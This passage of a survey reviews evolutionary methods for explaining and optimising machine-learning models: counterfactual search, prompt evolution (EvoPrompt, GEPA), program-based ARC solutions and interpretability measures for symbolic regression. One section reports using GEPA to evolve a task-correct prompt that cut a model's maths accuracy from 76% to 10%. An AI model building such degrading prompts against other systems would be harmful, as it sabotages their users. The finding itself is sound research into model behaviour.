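Tree ensembles such as the bank's loan model are a better case for evolution, even with full access to the model, because their output changes in steps and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (Kinjo, 2025) used simulated data to test a gradient-based optimiser that was supposed to stay within a distance of 3 from the original. On one problem, its average distance was 8.9 for a random forest and 11.2 for LightGBM, another tree ensemble, and some results were more than 40 away. NSGA-II, which searched for changes that satisfied several models together, averaged about 2.8.

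Other methods can find counterfactuals for trees without evolution. An integer program can represent each branch as a yes-or-no variable, but this is slow for large ensembles. Feature Tweaking finds the trees that vote against the applicant, then looks for the smallest change that reverses both one of those votes and the ensemble's decision.

### When the interface returns only a label

Finding counterfactuals is harder for the auditor, whose interface returns only "approve" or "decline", without a probability. An application that just misses approval gets the same validity score as one that is far from approval. MOC therefore has no measure of progress toward approval until it happens to find an approved application. NICE has the same problem, because it chooses which value to copy by how much each one improves the score. Estimated gradients are zero except right at the decision boundary.

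The auditor can get around this by starting from an approved application and moving back towards the declined one. MOC has a setting that fills the first population with past records. A simpler method is to halve the gap repeatedly. If the model declines a request for $12,680 and approves an otherwise identical one for $2,680, she tries $7,680 next. After ten queries, she knows the limit to within $10, provided the decision changes only once between the two original amounts. Researchers studying attacks on image classifiers have developed more elaborate methods that follow the decision boundary using only labels. WhatIf works with labels without modification.

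### MOC against specialised methods

Dandl and colleagues also compared MOC with three methods that each work only on certain models, counting how often at least one of MOC's counterfactuals dominated one of theirs on the four goals.

| Rival | Models it handles | Share dominated by MOC, by dataset |
|---|---|---|
| DiCE | Neural networks and logistic regression | 100% on all ten |
| Feature Tweaking | Random forests | 20% to 100% on nine |
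| Recourse | Logistic regression | 31% to 100% on six |

DiCE did very poorly, but the comparison used MOC's own goals, and DiCE ran on its default settings while MOC had been tuned on other datasets. Recourse, which uses integer programming, did much better. MOC dominated fewer than half of Recourse's counterfactuals on two datasets and exactly half on a third, mainly because Recourse often stayed closer to the original input. As with decision trees, the exact method was a serious competitor on the models it could handle. The benchmark doesn't report how often the rivals' counterfactuals dominated MOC's.

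### Putting validity first

Doyle-Finch and Freitas object to treating validity as just one of four goals, since a changed application that the model still declines is useless. They kept most of MOC's code but replaced Pareto selection with lexicographic selection, which compares candidates on the most important goal first. If two candidates differ by more than 0.01 in validity, the better one wins. Otherwise the comparison moves to the next goal, and so on.

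They tested two orders on five datasets with three types of model, using about 50 cases for each combination. The table shows averages over everything each method returned.

| | MOC | Validity, then distance | Validity, then number of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 45.2% | 93.7% | 93.5% |
| Distance from original | 0.042 | 0.058 | 0.061 |
| Features changed | 1.86 | 1.73 | 1.58 |
| Distance from nearest record | 0.042 | 0.067 | 0.069 |

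The difference in validity matters less than it seems to, because MOC returned about 70 candidates per case, and a user would typically have around 30 left after filtering out the failures. The lexicographic version returns only one, so if it fails, the applicant gets no valid counterfactual. This happened in more than half of the cases when the method explained a support vector machine trained on credit data with 23 features. The invalid candidates also make MOC's average distance misleadingly low, because many of them fail by staying too close to the original. The share of applicants who get at least one valid counterfactual from each method would be a more useful measure.

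The tolerance of 0.01 also becomes looser as the number of features grows, because Gower distance is an average over features. With 23 features, one candidate can change a feature by 23% of its range more than another candidate does, and the two still tie on distance.

The same study also addresses counterfactuals that fail when a person goes beyond the suggested change. Suppose an applicant learns from a counterfactual that a salary of £50,000 would be enough. She finds a job that pays £55,000, but a nonlinear model can still decline her. Doyle-Finch and Freitas therefore push each changed number further in the same direction, in about ten steps, until it reaches the limit of the training data. They record the share of steps at which the counterfactual remains valid and add it to the validity goal. With this check, the share of valid results from the lexicographic versions rose from about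 89% to 98%. However, the check can take ten extra queries for every changed number in every valid candidate. The researchers gave all versions the same number of generations, but the versions with the check used far more queries.

### If the model changes

It may take an applicant a year to raise her income, and the bank may have retrained its model by then. Navas-Palencia notes that counterfactuals are useful only if the model stays the same. Searching for the smallest change increases the risk, because it favours applications that barely pass. If the search instead requires, for example, a predicted probability of at least 60% when 50% would be enough, the application may still pass after a small change to the model.

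Even without retraining, equally accurate models can lead to different advice. In Kinjo's example, an applicant would need £5,000 more income under one model and £15,000 more under another. Kinjo's method trains several models on the same data, keeps the most accurate, and uses NSGA-II to find changes that improve the predictions of all of them, with a cap on the distance.

In two simulations, Kinjo knew the true formula behind the data and could check how often a suggested change really improved the outcome:

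| Search | Smooth formula | Formula with jumps |
|---|---|---|
| NSGA-II on three models | 100% | 96.0% |
| Gradient-based search, neural network | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient-based search, LightGBM | 76.5% | 71.0% |
| Gradient-based search, random forest | 70.5% | 65.5% |
| Gradient-based search, four models combined into one | 2.0% | 41.0% |

A single neural network did at least as well as the three models together. The poor results for tree ensembles could come from relying on one model or from using gradients on trees, and the table doesn't show which. A genetic algorithm that used only the most accurate model reached 96.2% on the smooth formula, so adding more models made little difference there. The simulations also don't cover the bank retraining its model on later data, which should worry the applicant most.

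### Signals and images

A pulse recording from a wearable sensor is a much larger input than a loan application. Each recording used in *EvoMorph* (Ceylan, Tabin and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,000 measurements taken over 32 seconds. A search that changed single measurements at random would produce spikes that no heart could make.

EvoMorph therefore blends in stretches of real, smoothed recordings, fading them in and out to avoid sudden jumps. Its search has three goals: keeping features such as the strength and rhythm of the pulse, avoiding steep jumps, and reaching a target prediction. It uses NSGA-III, a successor to NSGA-II that spreads candidates along preset directions. Ceylan and colleagues test it on predictions of heart rate, breathing rate and blood oxygen, using data from 53 patients. Their baseline, much like WhatIf, is a similar real recording with a different outcome.

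Their target, however, is a narrow range around the patient's true value. If the model was already right, it must predict nearly the same value for the altered recording as for the original. This tests whether the model is stable, and the researchers also use the spread of these predictions to estimate its uncertainty. The method doesn't show what would have to change for a patient's heart rate to fall, as a counterfactual normally would.

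*Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power* (2022) applies a multi-objective search to images. The resulting Pareto fronts show the trade-offs between the realism of an altered image, the size of the change, and the change's effect on the model's output.

### Correct about the model, bad for the person

A counterfactual can be correct and still be bad advice. Dandl and colleagues explain a logistic regression that gave a 48-year-old woman an 89% probability of having diabetes. One of MOC's counterfactuals changes only her blood glucose, from 120 to 28, a level at which people can have seizures or lose consciousness. Two others reduce her glucose to about 3. Another cuts her body mass index from 42.3 to 15.4, which would make her severely underweight. Recourse's suggestions all required her to become about 20 years younger.

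The plausibility goal should have prevented this, but the dataset records missing glucose readings as zero, so a reading of 3 is close to the recorded values of some patients. One of the candidates with a glucose level of 3 had a better plausibility score than the one with 28. Users can set limits on each feature, but someone has to notice that the limits are needed.

This model estimates whether a patient has diabetes, and lowering one reading, even to a realistic value, doesn't necessarily treat the disease. Asking for a smaller loan, by contrast, can reduce the risk of default. But in another example from the same paper, all 82 valid counterfactuals shortened a 48-month loan. Repaying the same amount over 24 months would roughly double the monthly payment, and the applicant may have chosen the longer term to avoid that. The loan model was also only 64% accurate, so a favorable prediction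 is weak evidence that she could afford the loan.

Changing one feature can also change another. An applicant who switches employers to earn more resets her years in the current job to zero, and the model may decline her for that instead. In the package paper, Dandl and colleagues note that most methods, including all three in their package, ignore such causal links because people rarely know them well enough to write them down. *Causality-based Counterfactual Explanation for Classification Models* (2021) tries to include causal links in a search that also uses a modified NSGA-II. The auditor could check this applicant's case with one more query that combines the higher income with zero years in the job.

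## Language models behind an interface

Suppose the bank replaces its loan model with a large language model that reads each application as a letter and answers "approve" or "decline". The auditor can still change the income in the letter, send it again and see whether the answer changes. In that sense, the outputs-only argument applies directly to language models, including the many that outsiders can only query.

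The search is much bigger, though. If each word in a 100-word letter has 10,000 possible replacements, a million versions differ from the original in one word and about 500 billion differ in two. Zhou and colleagues admit that explanations of large language models may miss key behaviours. Most of the evolutionary work on these models has been aimed at finding prompts that make them perform better, rather than at explaining them.

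### EvoPrompt: breeding instructions

A prompt is the text that tells a language model what to do, and small changes in wording can alter the model's accuracy a lot. Random edits usually produce nonsense, so *EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to do the crossover and mutation, as LLEGO later did for decision trees.

The search starts with a population of prompts, some written by people and some by a model. It scores each one by running it on a development set of tasks with known answers. In the simpler version, it draws two parent prompts with probability proportional to score, then asks the language model to combine them and alter the result. After producing as many new prompts as there were old ones, it keeps the best half of the combined group. It never uses the model's weights, gradients or output probabilities.

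The other version imitates differential evolution, an algorithm for lists of numbers that makes a new candidate y from three others:

y = a + F(b − c)

With prompts, the language model finds the parts where b and c differ, rewrites only those parts, and adds them to the best prompt so far. It then crosses the result with an existing prompt, and the search keeps the better of the old and new versions.

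On seven text-classification datasets, handwritten instructions gave the small open model Alpaca-7b an average accuracy of 71.1%. APE, which uses a language model to generate and resample prompts without evolution, reached 73.8%, and the two versions of EvoPrompt reached 76.3% and 77.1%. On 22 harder reasoning tasks with GPT-3.5, the two versions improved on a standard prompt by an average of only 2.5 and 3.5 points, in a single run each.

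Choosing parents by score made little difference. Random choice gave 48.7% on one dataset, against 49.9% for choice by score, and the two methods scored almost the same on a text-simplification task. This is expected, because a prompt that scores 50% is only slightly more likely to become a parent than one that scores 45%. Most of the selection happens when the search discards the worse half of the prompts.

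### GEPA: learning from what went wrong

A score of 0 tells a search that a prompt failed but gives no hint why. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, give the language model more to work with:

1. GEPA draws a prompt from its pool and runs it on three training tasks.
2. It records the model's written reasoning and any use of tools, along with comments from the program that marks the answers. These might be a compiler error or a list of documents that the model failed to find.
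3. It shows all this to a language model, which works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
4. It runs the new prompt on the same three tasks. If the score improves, GEPA tests the prompt on a larger validation set and adds it to the pool.

GEPA chooses which prompt to rewrite from a Pareto front that treats each validation task as a separate goal. Suppose prompt A solves tasks 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves tasks 1 and 4, and prompt C solves tasks 1 and 2. GEPA drops C because A dominates it, but keeps B because B solves task 4, which A doesn't. A has the best score on three tasks and B on two, so GEPA picks A 60% of the time and B 40%. The goals don't include a prompt's length or how easily people can read it.

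Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights. GRPO used 24,000 runs for each task. The table shows the scores for Qwen3 8B, a small model with public weights.

| Task | Before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
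| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA scored about six points higher than GRPO on average, and GRPO won only on AIME-2025. The paper's headline figure of "up to 35x fewer" runs counts only the 678 runs before GEPA found its best prompt for IFBench, and nobody could have known then that the search would find nothing better. GEPA used between 3.4 and 13 times fewer runs than GRPO if every run is counted.

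The comparison with other prompt optimisers is more relevant to the evolutionary argument, because they also need only outputs and had nearly the same number of runs. GPT-4.1 mini started at an average of 53.0. MIPROv2, which uses Bayesian optimisation, raised this to 58.7, TextGrad to 59.1 and GEPA to 65.2. Keeping a varied pool of prompts also helped. When Agrawal and colleagues always rewrote the current best prompt instead, the average gain on four tasks with Qwen3 8B fell from 12.4 points to 6.1. Crossover was less useful, raising the average slightly on GPT-4.1 mini and lowering it on Qwen3 8B.

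This is good evidence for the strong form of the outputs-only claim, but what GEPA produces is a better prompt, not an explanation.

### Improving a model without explaining it

GEPA's prompts are readable. For HotpotQA, it started with a one-line instruction to produce a search query. The evolved prompt contains instructions to look for what the first search missed. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish but the question concerns the whole region, the model should search for the region.

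That is sound advice about the task, but it doesn't show why the model searched badly before or how it uses the advice now. Prompts evolved on Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by nine points, more than MIPROv2 or TextGrad achieved by working on GPT-4.1 mini directly. Much of what GEPA learns is therefore probably about the tasks, since advice that fitted only one model's quirks would have done little for another.

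Agrawal and colleagues came closer to explanation with the opposite experiment, in which they used GEPA to search for a prompt that made GPT-5 Mini worse at competition mathematics while still describing the task correctly. The resulting prompt included added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, and accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. The model had started ending most of its answers with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of the actual answer.

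Like a counterfactual, the altered prompt shows something true about the model's behaviour, but the cause of the failure is less clear. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the trivia interacted with the strict formatting rule, but that rule was also reworded in the evolved prompt. Testing the new wording without the trivia, and the old wording with it, would help separate the effects of the two changes. Even then, the auditor would know which words caused the failure but not what happened inside the model.

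### The price of a program that can be checked

A user can ask the model for a program that produces the answer, rather than for the answer alone. Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of this approach in *The Price of an Explanation*, using the 120 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one task, the rule is to recolour every yellow plus sign light blue.

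Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash in three ways. In the first, the model answered directly, up to 12 times per test grid, and they took the two most common answers. In the second, it wrote up to 16 programs per task, using a vocabulary of 91 functions designed for grid puzzles of this kind. In the third, it wrote one or two programs, which an evolutionary algorithm then varied, with further calls to the model if the budget allowed. Any program can be run on the example pairs, and the researchers call it an explanation if it reproduces all of them.

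The model solved 93 tasks by answering directly, while the best program method solved 68. The program methods usually found a program that fitted the examples. One search method's results included a perfect fit for 106 of the 120 tasks, but the submitted programs failed on the new grids for at least 38 of those. The auditor's debt tree had the same weakness, since it matched every application in her sample for the wrong reason.

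The comparison was somewhat unfair to programs, because direct answering used 16.7 model calls per task and the program methods used at most 16. But direct answering also did better at low budgets. With a single answer per test grid, or 1.39 calls per task, it scored 63.8, and evolution needed about five calls to match that.

Evolution recovered part of the loss without extra calls. The scores below are averaged over three sets of starting programs and give partial credit for tasks with several test grids.

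| Model calls per task | Sampled programs | After evolution | Extra tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.8 | 51.7 | 9.89 |
| 2 | 49.2 | 58.4 | 9.22 |

With two calls, evolution closed about 60% of the gap between sampled programs and the single direct answers. It tried about 3,000 programs per task, and the median search took seven seconds. The benefit mostly disappeared at higher budgets. With up to 16 calls, evolution scored 66.9 and plain sampling scored 66.3, although evolution used only about half of its calls because it could stop once it had two different programs that fitted every example.

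The language model supplied the ideas. On its own, evolution started from random programs in the same vocabulary and found none that fitted the examples for any task. In a second test, on programs that correct errors in quantum computers, evolution did better when it started from the model's programs than from random ones in all five matched runs. It never did better than when it started from programs based on experts' published methods.

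Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues write that another search method, such as Monte Carlo tree search, could replace the evolutionary algorithm. They compared evolution only with sampling more programs, so the gain shows that searching around existing programs helps, but not that evolution is the best way to do it.

Using programs instead of direct answers lowered the score more with a better model. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, single direct answers scored 94.9 and two sampled programs scored 55.4. Evolution raised the program score by 8.2 tasks, which closed only about a fifth of the gap. The model may have seen some of these public tasks in training, which could inflate the direct-answer score in particular.

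A correct program explains the puzzle, because it specifies the rule exactly and anyone can run it, but it doesn't explain how the model solves the puzzle when it answers directly. The model may reach the same grid in a different way, and in 28 tasks its direct answer was right when none of the programs in the restricted vocabulary were. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues mention asking the model for a program that explains an answer it has already given, but they didn't try it. Such a program would still be a surrogate, and it would need testing on new grids.

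Readable code does not guarantee an understandable search either. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *EvoMaestro* that experts struggled to see the ideas behind 50 evolved programs from their code and scores.

### Translating an explanation back into a formula

Most people would rather have an explanation in words. But written explanations are harder to check than programs, and language models are good at writing plausible explanations. In *Evolving Explanations*, Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026) test a written explanation by turning it back into mathematics.

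They start with a formula that a symbolic regression program has fitted to data. One language model describes the formula in words. Another sees only the description and writes down the formula it implies. A program then evaluates both formulas on 200 inputs and takes the largest difference:

δ = max |g(x) − f(x)|

where f is the original formula and g the reconstructed one. The explanation passes if δ is at most 2% of the standard deviation of the quantity being predicted. If it fails, the first model writes a more detailed one. There are five levels of detail, from a sentence on the overall trend to an account of every term.

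Of 250 runs on five datasets, 84.0% passed, with a median level one step above the simplest. The pass rate was 100% on a dataset where the formula was the product of two variables, and 62% on the hardest dataset. It was 90% on a dataset where the formulas fitted the data badly. A high pass rate is appropriate there because the text has to describe the formula, not the data.

Mayrhuber and colleagues call δ a measure of faithfulness. It is closer to fidelity, since it compares outputs on a stated set of inputs, although taking the largest difference is stricter than taking an average. A description that merely restated the formula term by term would pass perfectly, but it wouldn't help anyone who couldn't already read the formula. Some copying of numbers seems unavoidable. At the next-to-simplest level, a description only has to give the terms and their directions, but a statement like "the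 prediction rises with body mass index" doesn't contain a coefficient. Descriptions of formulas with several coefficients could hardly have passed at that level without quoting the numbers.

The same small model, Llama 3 8B, filled both roles, so the reader may have understood phrases that a person would find vague. Mayrhuber and colleagues leave a study with human readers to future work.

The method is also barely evolutionary. It is described as an evolution strategy with one parent and one offspring, but each new explanation is written from scratch at the next level of detail and inherits nothing from the one before.

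Translating back could still be useful for language models. A second model could read an explanation of the bank's system and predict the system's decisions on new letters. Comparing those predictions with the real decisions would expose a fluent but wrong explanation. But the auditor would have to pay for the letters, whereas evaluating a formula on 200 inputs costs almost nothing.

### The bill

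Providers charge by the token, a word or part of a word, and charge more for output than for input. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI lists prices from $0.10 and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna to $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra. Willison's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* gives $1.50 and $9 for the model of that name.

MOC's default search took 3,520 queries to find counterfactuals for one applicant. If the auditor ran a search of that size on Claude Fable 5.2, with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens per query, she would use 3.52 million input tokens at $8 per million and 1.76 million output tokens at $40 per million, for a total cost of $98.56. But models that reason at length before answering produce far more output. In the ARC tests on Gemini 3.8 Flash, a direct answer took about 4,900 input tokens and 21,800 output tokens. The table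 applies both sets of token counts to each model.

| Model | Short answers | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $1 | $40 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $21 | $716 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $99 | $3,207 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $123 | $4,009 |

Explaining 100 declined applications would cost 100 times as much, so the auditor could afford it for short answers from a cheap model but probably not for long reasoning from an expensive one. She can't switch to a cheaper model, because she has to explain the one the bank uses. Improving prompts is easier to afford, because one good prompt can be reused for every later query. GEPA's searches on GPT-4.1 mini cost a total of $86 for all six tasks.

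### What the outputs leave out

A language model may give different answers to the same query. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues ran one of their searches eight times with the same starting programs and the same random seed. The scores ranged from 63.3 to 68.3, and results differed on 23 of the 120 tasks, because the model's responses during the search varied. If the bank's model approves a changed letter once, the auditor therefore has to send it several more times before she can call it a counterfactual, which multiplies the cost of testing each letter.

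She may not always be querying the same model, either. Anthropic says that a less capable model answers many of the queries flagged by Fable 5.2's biology and cybersecurity safeguards. If a search varies the wording of a question about viruses, some wordings could trigger the safeguards, and an abrupt change in the answers might then come from the switch between models.

More queries can reduce these problems, but no number of queries can show how a model computes its answers. One model might answer every sum below 100 from memory while another adds the digits and carries. If both are always right, their outputs on these sums are identical. Larger sums might reveal the difference, but two models can give the same output for every possible input and still compute it differently. The difference matters to anyone who wants to edit a model or predict how further training will change it. A model's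 own account of how it did a sum is also output, and it needs checking like any other explanation.

Checking an explanation against a language model's computation requires access to the model's internals. Zhou and colleagues describe mechanistic interpretability, which analyses a network's internal activity to work out the algorithm it has learned. They also cite evolutionary methods that describe language models' behaviour by mapping how they respond to different inputs. EvoPrompt, GEPA and the two 2026 studies of programs and formulas don't test an explanation of a language model against the model's internals.

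Such a test is feasible because models like Qwen3 8B have public weights. Researchers could evolve an explanation from the model's outputs alone, use it to predict which internal signals should affect an answer, then alter those signals and see whether the answer changes as predicted. They could also train a small model to follow a hidden rule, such as declining anyone who mentions a missed payment, and see whether an evolutionary search through the interface finds it. For comparison, random search and a language model that guesses the rule from a few hundred examples should get the same number of queries as the evolutionary search.

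## Making interpretability itself the objective

An evolutionary algorithm can trade accuracy against interpretability only if a program can compute a number for each. Accuracy is easy to compute. For interpretability, most of the methods described so far count splits, rules or conditions, on the assumption that people find smaller models easier to understand. Two newer approaches are meant to measure understanding more directly. One predicts it from people's answers to a quiz, and the other gives a language model a comprehension test.

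### Counting the parts of a formula

Most of the work on this problem concerns symbolic regression, which means searching for a formula that fits data. Ordinary regression fixes the form in advance, for example risk = a + b × debt + c × income, and finds only a, b and c. Symbolic regression also searches for the form. The usual measure of a formula's size is the number of variables, constants and operations it contains. For example,

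risk = debt / income + 0.2 × (missed payments)

has three variables, one constant and three operations, so its size is seven.

Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, describe genetic programming and sparse regression as two main approaches. Sparse regression starts from a list of candidate terms and keeps the fewest that describe the data well. It needs relatively little data, but it can't find a term that isn't on the list.

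PySR, a popular genetic programming tool, finds the most accurate formula at each size, then recommends one by comparing each gain in accuracy with the number of parts added. Suppose the best formulas with 3, 5 and 9 parts have errors of 8, 2 and 1.8. Going from three parts to five reduces the error by 6, while the next four parts reduce it by only 0.2, so PySR would recommend the five-part formula. *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow* (2026) uses 25 runs of PySR and sometimes overrules the tool's recommendation to get better accuracy. When several formulas are about equally good, it prefers those that turned up in more of the runs.

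Many symbolic regression programs do little to limit the size of their formulas. In *Less is More*, Virgolin and colleagues point out that several programs in SRBench, a large benchmark, produce formulas with more than 100 parts on average. In their experience, formulas of that size are too large to interpret. They blame the usual forms of crossover and mutation, which replace or stack large blocks and work badly when formulas have to stay small. Their own program, GP-GOMEA, identifies patterns of parts that work well together and passes them on. It achieves some of the benchmark's best trade-offs between accuracy and size.

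In *Minimalist Genetic Programming*, Trujillo (2026) also sees bloat as a main obstacle to interpretability, but concludes that evolution itself is the problem. His program borrows from a theory of human syntax and builds formulas by repeatedly joining two pieces. Given a suitable starting vocabulary, it consistently recovered the exact formula on problems where standard genetic programming struggled.

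Even a short formula can be hard to understand if its variables are obscure. In *EvoIQA*, Gupta, Bakurov and colleagues (2026) evolve formulas that predict how people will rate the quality of a distorted image, and call their method "fully explainable". Their main formula uses seven features and has about 20 parts. But one feature is the average divergence between two fitted distributions of colour values, and few people could say how an image would look if that value doubled. The researchers also say they restricted the search to arithmetic to keep the formulas readable, but the printed formula contains two square roots.

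### A penalty for additive models

A generalised additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

prediction = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

A person can plot each curve and see what that feature contributes. Someone still has to decide which features to include and how flexible each curve should be. Shankar and Cohen (2026), in *Genetic Generalized Additive Models*, leave these choices to NSGA-II. Each candidate specifies whether to omit a feature, give it a straight line or give it a curve, and how smooth to make the curve. The search minimises prediction error and a complexity penalty,

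C = 0.7U + 0.3S

where S is the share of available features that the model uses. U is the average width of the 95% confidence intervals around the curves, as a fraction of the range of the values being predicted. A model that uses two of eight features, with intervals averaging 5% of the range, has a penalty of 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.11.

They tested the method on California house prices with five random seeds. They took three models from each front and compared them with a standard additive model that used all eight features and with an unrestricted decision tree. The table shows the averages.

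| Model | Typical error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved, lowest error | $65,200 | 0.28 |
| Evolved, compromise | $68,300 | 0.11 |
| Evolved, lowest penalty | $73,400 | 0.05 |
| Standard additive model | $67,300 | 0.44 |
| Decision tree | $69,200 | – |

The lowest-penalty models must have used only one feature, because two would already give a penalty of 0.075. Their errors were only about $6,000 larger than the standard model's. But the standard model had to use every feature, so its penalty was easy to beat. A routine that dropped the least useful features one by one might have done as well as NSGA-II.

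The penalty is also a strange measure of interpretability, because it counts wide confidence intervals against a model. Intervals shrink as data accumulates, so collecting more records would make the same curves count as simpler. Shankar and Cohen also praise their models for the wide intervals they penalize, because an interval that widens where data is scarce shows the user where the model is uncertain.

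### Do smaller models help people?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. In the first experiment, some had a model with two features (bathrooms and floor area) and others had one with eight. Half of each group could see the coefficients, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and the other half saw only the predictions. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for all but one apartment, so the main difference was in how the researchers presented them.

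People who could see the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. Those who saw all eight coefficients were the worst, behind even the people who saw none. This supports using size as a measure of interpretability, at least for predicting a model's output.

But understanding the small model didn't lead people to use it better. They followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its coefficients hidden, although everyone would have done better on average by following the model.

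The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and at $350,000 per bathroom the model priced it much too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with lower prices, but not in a third, in which people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. In a fourth experiment, a message pointing out the odd combination of rooms removed the difference between the two groups. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself.

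A warning about unusual applicants may therefore do more to help the bank's loan officers catch the model's mistakes than removing another split. Size is also a poor guide to interpretability when comparing different kinds of model. The students in Bastani and colleagues' study did better with a tree than with a much shorter rule list.

### Learning a score from readers

Another way to measure interpretability is to test which formulas people understand. For *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) put a quiz online, recruited university staff, students and users of Reddit and Twitter, and received 2,672 answers from 334 people. Half the questions were about a formula's output, such as which of four numbers was closest to the result for given inputs. The other half were about its behaviour, such as whether the output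 stays within limits as one variable changes. People also rated their confidence in each answer.

The researchers grouped formulas with similar structures and multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. If 60% of the answers were right and the average confidence was 0.5, the score was 30%. They dropped groups with fewer than ten answers, which left 73 data points, and fitted this predictor:

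score = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5n₁ − 3.4n₂ − 4.5n₃

Here ℓ is the number of parts, n₁ is the number of operations and n₂ is the number of non-arithmetic operations, such as sines and square roots. The last term, n₃, counts how often one non-arithmetic operation is applied directly to the result of another.

The predictor can rate a formula with more parts as more interpretable than one with fewer. The sum of five variables has nine parts, four of them operations, and scores 79.1 − 1.8 − 2.0 = 75.3. The formula sin(cos(x)) has only three parts, but it scores 66.2 because it has two non-arithmetic operations, one inside the other. Adding another variable to a sum lowers the score by 0.9 points, while taking the sine of an expression lowers it by at least 4.1.

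That matches most people's experience of mathematics, but the predictor explains only about half of the variation in the scores. It also combines two skills that may not occur together, since someone can calculate a formula's output correctly without knowing how that output changes as an input grows.

The researchers then ran NSGA-II on 13 datasets, using either the learned score or a plain count of parts as the second goal. For nine datasets, the most accurate formulas on the fronts from the learned score had significantly lower errors on new data than those on the fronts from the count. But the formulas compared weren't always equally readable. On data about the noise from aircraft wings, the learned score led to 13-part formulas with an error of 0.519, while the count led to five-part formulas with an error of 0.586. The five-part formulas were more readable by both measures.

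On Boston house prices, using the learned score instead of the other measure led to formulas with nine parts rather than four, but with fewer non-arithmetic operations. Showing both kinds of formula to new readers would have settled which was easier to understand, but the researchers only inspected the formulas themselves.

They suggest that the lower errors came from a more varied population. A score with four components allows more formulas to coexist on the front than a simple count does, which helps the search avoid getting stuck. If so, the learned score improved accuracy for a reason largely unrelated to how easily people can read the formulas.

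### Letting one user steer the search

The quiz produces one score for everybody, although a statistician and a loan officer may find different formulas difficult. Supporters of evolution answer that the user can give feedback during the search. *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2021) presents a system that repeatedly shows the user two of the evolving formulas, and the user clicks on the one that seems easier to interpret. A neural network learns from these clicks to score other formulas, and NSGA-II uses its score as the second goal. To reduce the number of clicks needed, the network starts from the quiz-based score, and the system then shows the user the formulas whose scores are most uncertain. One run takes about ten minutes.

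Sixty-one engineering students tried the method on Boston house prices and German credit records. After a run, each student compared formulas from that run with about equally accurate ones from earlier runs that used the quiz-based score or a count of parts. The students didn't know which formulas came from which run.

For simple formulas, the source made little difference. For more complex ones, the students preferred the personalised formulas to those from the quiz-based score by roughly 15 percentage points on the house prices and 10 on the credit records. They also preferred the personalised formulas to those from the count of parts by about 20 points on the house prices, but preferred the latter by about 7 on the credit records. The researchers call the preference for personalised formulas "only marginal". Personalisation also made the formulas slightly less accurate, probably because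 the network's scores were noisy.

The students weren't told what the variables meant, so they could judge a formula only by its shape. A loan officer might prefer a longer formula based on debt and income to a shorter one based on two facts that make no sense together. The trial also measured which formulas people liked, not whether they could use them. In the first apartment experiment, people reported more confidence in the small, visible model than in the large, hidden one, but followed both equally closely.

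Evolution fits this kind of feedback well because selection only requires a comparison between formulas. But it has competition here too. *Interactive Symbolic Regression through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents Sym-Q, which builds formulas step by step and lets experts take part in the design. Users can also apply their judgment after the search. *rEGGression* (Olivetti de França and Kronberger, 2025) offers an interactive tool for exploring formulas from any symbolic regression program.

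### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. Only 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. The researchers read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, reported a study with people.

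The true share is probably higher, because Suh and colleagues' list of search phrases didn't include "user study", one of the most common names for this kind of research. The abstract of the 2018 preprint on apartment prices mentions 3,800 participants but contains none of the required phrases, so the search would have missed it. Suh and colleagues note that even if their count were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would have tested their explanations on people.

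Many of the studies they did find were weak. Some only asked participants whether they thought an explanation was explainable, or compared it with an obviously bad one. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part.

### A language model sits the test

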